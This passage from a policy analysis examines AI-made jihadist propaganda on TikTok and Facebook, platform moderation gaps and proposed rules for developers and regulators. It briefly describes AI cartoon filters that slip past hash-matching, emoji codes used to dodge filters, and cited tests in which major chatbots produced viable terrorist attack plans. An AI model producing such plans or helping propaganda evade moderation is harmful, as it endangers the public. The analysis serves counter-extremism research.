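Two outside reports support part of this. ISD cites a United Nations monitoring report that found some evidence that the younger the recruit, the less ideology matters in recruitment, and that violence itself can be the attraction. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2026 that the boundaries between terrorist ideologies were blurring and that jihadist attackers sometimes showed less ideological depth. The Total Christian Death accounts are another example, since some also express admiration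 for Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that has nothing to do with jihadism.

The investigation's own evidence is weaker. ISD selected videos by who appeared in them, so fans of mass killers and bored trolls entered the sample alongside Islamic State supporters. Such a sample will contain many people with little interest in ideology, so it can't show that Islamic State's supporters have lost interest in it. To show that, ISD would need to compare young supporters now with those of five years ago, which it does not do. It also doesn't publish how many of the 71 accounts fell into each group, so readers can't check the claim that Total Christian Death supporters drive much of the production.

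The analysts also relied on inference for this sorting, since they had no contact with the producers. An account that posts Hashim at a football match could belong to a believer with a sense of humour or to a 15-year-old who wants to shock classmates. ISD treats users' descriptions of themselves as role-players as a sign of trolling, but a real supporter could also use that description as cover.

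Jokes may have replaced sermons in jihadist propaganda, but several of ISD's examples are still quite ideological and target the same enemies. The SpongeBob cartoons promote Islamic State's hatred of the Syrian government. The videos mock Shias, Yazidis and Christians, all groups that Islamic State has massacred. Even the Total Christian Death accounts express a crude grievance about who has killed whom.

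The claim about guidance has a similar problem, because trolls and fans of mass killers were never under the groups' authority and so cannot have abandoned it. Only the committed supporters could have, and ISD describes them as trying to spread official bulletins to a wider public, which fits the old call to media jihad fairly well. They may be ignoring the groups' rules on taste, but the investigation offers no evidence that they had read the advice on AI, let alone rejected it.

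### What came before AI

Much of what ISD describes is older than the AI tools. In 2020 and 2021, young supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda began copying the memes and slang of the extreme right, and ISD named them the "Alt-Jihad" at the time. Islamic State supporters were sharing SpongeBob memes in 2021. Others have been remaking the group's videos in Roblox for about five years. One remake, in which a fake spokesman tells Muslim players to "eliminate" unbelievers, drew 26,700 views. ISD acknowledges this history and presents Slop Jihad as its latest stage.

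AI isn't new to these circles either. By February 2024, GNET (2024) was reporting a large amount of TikTok content in which SpongeBob, other cartoon characters and well-known YouTubers seemed to sing battle nasheeds in cloned voices. What is new in 2026 is mostly the ready-made video template. Making a Roblox remake requires the patience to build a set, stage the scene and record a voice-over, whereas a stadium clip requires only a photograph and a few taps. That probably explains why people with no commitment to any group now make jihadist videos, and it is the best argument for ISD's view that AI has done more than make propaganda easier to produce.

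The formats also reflect what other TikTok users are watching. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study of 10,742 videos, in which the video-editing company Kapwing classed 59 percent of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk. ISD's observation accounts also received harmless AI videos, presumably because the analysts kept watching AI content, though ISD did not set out to test the algorithm. Young supporters of jihadist groups may have taken up slop, as they once took up far-right memes, because their feeds were full of it.

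The audience has also changed for other reasons. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (November 2026) linked that community's growing reach to its members' move from the older blogging site Tumblr to TikTok. This brought fans of mass killers onto a platform where jihadist supporters were already established, and the two groups could have found each other there without AI.

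## Whether AI or weak moderation explains the reach, and who should act

Propaganda may reach large audiences mainly because AI has made it more plentiful and appealing, or mainly because platforms fail to remove it. Companies such as Meta and TikTok are responsible for fixing the problem if their platforms leave terrorist videos online for months, and the companies that make AI tools share that responsibility if those tools are driving the growth in audience.

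### The case that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI

David Wells, a security consultant who used to head research at a United Nations counter-terrorism body, thinks AI has changed terrorism much less than governments feared. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) describes terrorists' use of AI up to September 2025 as "largely ad hoc and experimental". The AI newsreaders that announced Islamic State attacks in March and May 2024 attracted a lot of attention, but the format never became standard. Propagandists still relied mainly on ordinary audio, video and image editing. Wells found little evidence that the amount of terrorist material had surged, that it was reaching new groups of people, or that AI had made it more persuasive.

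The far right used AI more, including for anti-immigration images and videos in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. But an analysis that Wells cites found AI in only about 2 percent of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

Wells considers three possible obstacles to terrorists' use of AI: they may lack skills or money, counter-measures may be stopping them, or ageing and hierarchical groups may not see what AI offers. Wells tests these by comparing terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI quickly. Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people, and criminals buy chatbots without safeguards.

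None of the three obstacles explains much. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so skills and money are unlikely to be the problem. Platforms miss so much ordinary propaganda that they are unlikely to be catching the AI kind. Long-established, hierarchical criminal groups have also adopted AI, although Wells accepts that al-Qaeda tends to put survival ahead of innovation.

The two remaining explanations are that some terrorists have ideological objections that fraudsters don't share, and that AI may not offer propagandists much that they need. A fraudster with a cloned voice can steal money that was previously out of reach, but a supporter whose old battle footage already gets 70,000 views gains less from a synthetic presenter. Wells suggests that current conditions may be good enough for terrorist groups to carry on as they are.

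Wells did expect terrorists' use of generative AI to grow. Terrorists were slow to adopt cryptocurrency partly because few people used it, whereas some AI companies already had hundreds of millions of users. The Slop Jihad videos of 2026 fit this forecast because their makers borrowed templates that football fans were using.

Researchers may also have missed some early use. In interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they had started using AI years earlier. But the paper is mainly about how the group fights and operates, so this evidence does little to weaken Wells's argument about propaganda.

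In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material, analysed about 5,000 AI-made items from extremist spaces. Its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* calls them "a fraction of this kind of material" online. This could mean that there was far more AI-made propaganda than those 5,000 items, or that AI accounted for a small part of extremist material in general. The analysis also predates the video templates behind Slop Jihad, so it provides little evidence about the present.

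### Islamic State on Facebook without AI

Facebook provides the clearest evidence that Islamic State can find an audience without AI. In January 2026, McCafferty identified 158 prolific accounts there that supported the group (*Forgetting the basics?*, 2026). They had 375,788 followers between them, an average of 2,378 each, though many people may follow several. The largest had 35,000.

These users made little effort to hide. Forty-eight profile pictures showed the group's flag, seal or similar symbols, and 62 showed militants. The accounts posted unaltered official newsletters and videos, often with well-known slogans and the videos' titles. All 158 accounts were still active in March.

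Many of the accounts used Facebook's "professional mode", which lets a personal profile collect an unlimited number of public followers. Ayad found 105 Islamic State supporters using it. Of these, 96 had more than 338,000 followers in total, and most of the 96 called themselves "digital creators". In some countries the mode also lets users earn money from their content, but Ayad could not confirm that any of these accounts did. One of the accounts posted five official videos in full.

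McCafferty argues that the tools to remove this material already exist. From 2016 the major platforms made a sustained effort against Islamic State and drove it to Telegram and smaller services. One of their tools is a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. When a member company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the video's "hash", a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, so that other members can find copies automatically. The database should already hold hashes for much of the older footage that the 158 accounts posted, and software that recognises logos could find more of the material.

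This is strong evidence of poor enforcement on Facebook, but weaker evidence that moderation has declined, because McCafferty has no matching count from earlier years. 404 Media attributes the group's success directly to cuts in moderation, but Ayad, whose survey the article reports, says the cause of the higher engagement is unclear.

### What AI could add

ISD's main argument for AI's importance is that it makes content cheaper and faster to produce, as Hiller and Maristany de las Casas describe. The Slop Jihad investigation adds that AI gives supporters a continuous supply of propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism warns that a propagandist could turn one image into thousands of variants, or translate a text into many languages at once, and overwhelm moderators.

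So far, the evidence is strongest for translation, since AI-made English versions of Hitler's speeches have drawn millions of views. The gain for Islamic State is less certain because its supporters already translate a great deal. Ayad found a Telegram channel with more than 389 old videos subtitled in Bengali, and nothing in the survey indicates that AI produced the subtitles.

AI may be most useful for evading the tools McCafferty recommends. Hash matching works best on copies. Some systems tolerate small changes, such as a crop or a new border, but a filter that redraws every frame as a cartoon effectively creates a new video. ISD reports that anime versions of official Islamic State material seemed to get past moderation, though it doesn't know why.

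VOX-Pol, a network that studies online extremism, describes other disguises in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026). Jihadist supporters use AI interior-design tools to create images of luxurious rooms in which a television shows propaganda. They also make optical illusions that hide a leader's face in a landscape.

Weak moderation probably explains much of Islamic State's reach on Facebook. Few supporters there need to disguise videos with AI while the originals stay online. If Meta removed the originals reliably, more people would have a reason to disguise them. Better moderation would still be worthwhile, because disguising a video takes extra work and can make it harder for supporters to find.

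### Why average views cannot settle the question

Slop Jihad videos averaged about 36,000 views. That was fewer than the roughly 45,000 averaged by one Bengali-language Facebook account's excerpts from official Islamic State videos, but more than seven times the average for another Facebook outlet's mostly recycled footage.

ISD chose the Bengali account as an example of high engagement. It found Slop Jihad producers through TikTok's recommendations, which probably favour videos that are already popular. The Facebook views accumulated over one month, while the TikTok videos came from a six-month investigation, and ISD doesn't say how old they were. Removals also distort the averages, because a dull video that stays up for weeks can collect more views than a popular one that TikTok deletes within an hour.

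A fair test would compare AI and non-AI videos from the same accounts, on the same platform and about similar subjects. Researchers would pick the videos at random from everything those accounts posted, including videos the platform later removed, and count each video's views at the same point after posting, such as one week.

This would show whether AI videos attract more views, but not how much moderation matters. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar accounts under stricter and looser enforcement, perhaps in Arabic and Bengali, or track the same accounts before and after a policy change. Outsiders rarely see what a platform has deleted, so either test would probably need the company's cooperation or a regulator's help.

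### What ISD asks of platforms and governments

Most of ISD's recommendations are for the platforms. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas want them to enforce their existing rules on hate speech, election disinformation and AI content consistently, and to set up election teams with local and language expertise. They also want clear labels on AI content, which almost all the German posts lacked. Labels would help when viewers might mistake an image for a photograph, but would do little about a cartoon of SpongeBob with a rocket launcher, or about viewers who know that an image is fake and like its message.

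Ayad asks for more specialist moderators, especially in languages that bring platforms less money. Bengali-speaking supporters of Islamic State appeared to face less moderation on Facebook than others, and Kurdish accounts on TikTok seemed to stay online because of their language. The specialists would track whole networks and stop banned users from returning under new names.

Supporters also keep accounts on several services, so a ban on one achieves little. Ayad wants companies to work together, through bodies such as GIFCT, to remove whole networks instead of deleting accounts one by one. Europol coordinated takedowns of this kind in 2019 and 2024, and Ayad wants them done continually.

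Another request concerns automated detection of altered text. Supporters break up words so that filters don't recognise them, and one outlet circulated a list of 47 emojis to use as code for words such as "kill" and "bomb". Ayad acknowledges that automated systems also remove lawful posts, and better detection of disguised words could make that worse.

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas also want platforms to examine AI more closely in the risk assessments that EU law already requires, and to share their findings with regulators, auditors and, where feasible, researchers. This proposal would do more than ISD's others to fill the gaps in the institute's evidence, particularly if platforms shared data on removed posts.

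ISD asks governments and regulators to work with researchers continuously, not only around elections. ISD is a research organisation partly funded by governments, so it would benefit from this, but outside researchers do find material that platforms miss. Ayad wants governments to run communication campaigns that address the grievances Islamic State exploits, such as injustices against Muslims in Africa and Asia, and to back them with concrete action. The survey offers no evidence that such campaigns work. ISD has also called for British terrorism law to keep pace with online threats.

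### What AI developers could do

ISD's main studies of AI propaganda make almost no recommendations to the companies that make the tools. The German study's recommendations for "industry" concern social media platforms. The Slop Jihad investigation names PixVerse AI and Viggle AI as the source of dance videos and CapCut as the source of anime filters, but makes no recommendations.

ISD's *Terrorism, extremism, disinformation and artificial intelligence* (2024), written for policymakers, quotes a definition of "frontier" models as highly capable systems that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt society on a global scale. An application that makes a dead bomber appear to dance falls far below that threshold, so rules written only for frontier models would probably not cover it.

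Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that general filters for "violent extremist content" are too crude. Many look for obvious names, slogans or weapons, so they can miss a picture of the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle, or the lions and horses that jihadist supporters use as symbols. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test their models against the language and imagery of particular movements, publish the results, and exchange warnings with social media platforms.

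GIFCT (2025) also wrote a policy brief with Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation on "safety by design", which means building protections into a product before release.

If a template application blocks users from animating the face of a known attacker, nobody has to search for copies of the video later. Acting at the point of creation also helps on encrypted services such as SimpleX and Element, where Ayad found that supporters seem to face little risk of removal. It suits Slop Jihad particularly well because the videos depend on ready-made templates and the faces of well-known killers.

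But safeguards of this kind are easy to get around. Users can remove them from models that run on their own computers. Even the large companies' safeguards fail on much plainer requests. Juelich describes tests by the Government Accountability Office, a US congressional watchdog, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks.

A developer may also see only the harmless part of a video. A user can generate a clip of an unfamiliar man in a football stadium, then add a death toll and an Islamic State chant in another application. A filter strict enough to catch the original clip might also block a teacher, journalist or satirist with a good reason to depict the same man. This would stop them from speaking before they had published anything, and they may have no way to appeal.

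Platforms can see the caption, the soundtrack and the rest of the account, so they're better placed to judge what a video is for. They can also remove propaganda made without AI. But platforms act after publication and make mistakes, particularly under pressure. Blasiak (2025) warns in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* that strict deadlines encourage companies to remove borderline posts. Blasiak's example is France's 2020 Avia law, which would have required platforms to remove some hateful content within 24 hours and terrorist content within one hour. France's Constitutional Council struck down those requirements because they threatened free expression.

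On ISD's evidence, the platforms should act first. Safeguards in AI models would not have stopped the Bengali account from posting official Islamic State videos, or removed McCafferty's 158 Facebook accounts. Developers could do more about Slop Jihad, because a few applications supply popular formats. Neither platforms nor developers have an easy answer to the AfD's AI posters, because many of them are lawful political speech.

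### Labelling and liability in EU and UK law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires certain users of AI to disclose deepfakes, meaning images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. When the EU adopted the Act, it set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. A painted eagle with a German flag is not a deepfake, and the rules are looser for satire and art. A good deal of the German sample would therefore remain unlabelled even if everyone complied.

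Hiller and Maristany de las Casas say the AI Act places its duties on the "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems, not on users. This is a little too simple, because the definition of "deployer" they quote covers any person or organisation using AI, except for personal, non-professional activity. A political party that makes campaign videos would seem to qualify, while a teenager who posts jihadist memes for fun would not. The Digital Services Act mentions prominent labels as one way to reduce risk but does not require them.

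Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including terrorist material. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it does not fit stand-alone video generators well.

British interest in AI and terrorism has grown since then. Jonathan Hall, the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, made AI the theme of an annual report to Parliament in July 2025, as Allen noted in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025).

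Prosecuting a developer for a user's propaganda would be difficult. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, publishing a statement that encourages terrorism is an offence only if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. A company that sells dance templates to millions of people rarely has either state of mind, and the user usually publishes the video. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who built a tool specifically to produce terrorist propaganda. A legal duty to test products before release would avoid the need to prove intent or recklessness, because a regulator would only have to show that the company had failed to run the tests.
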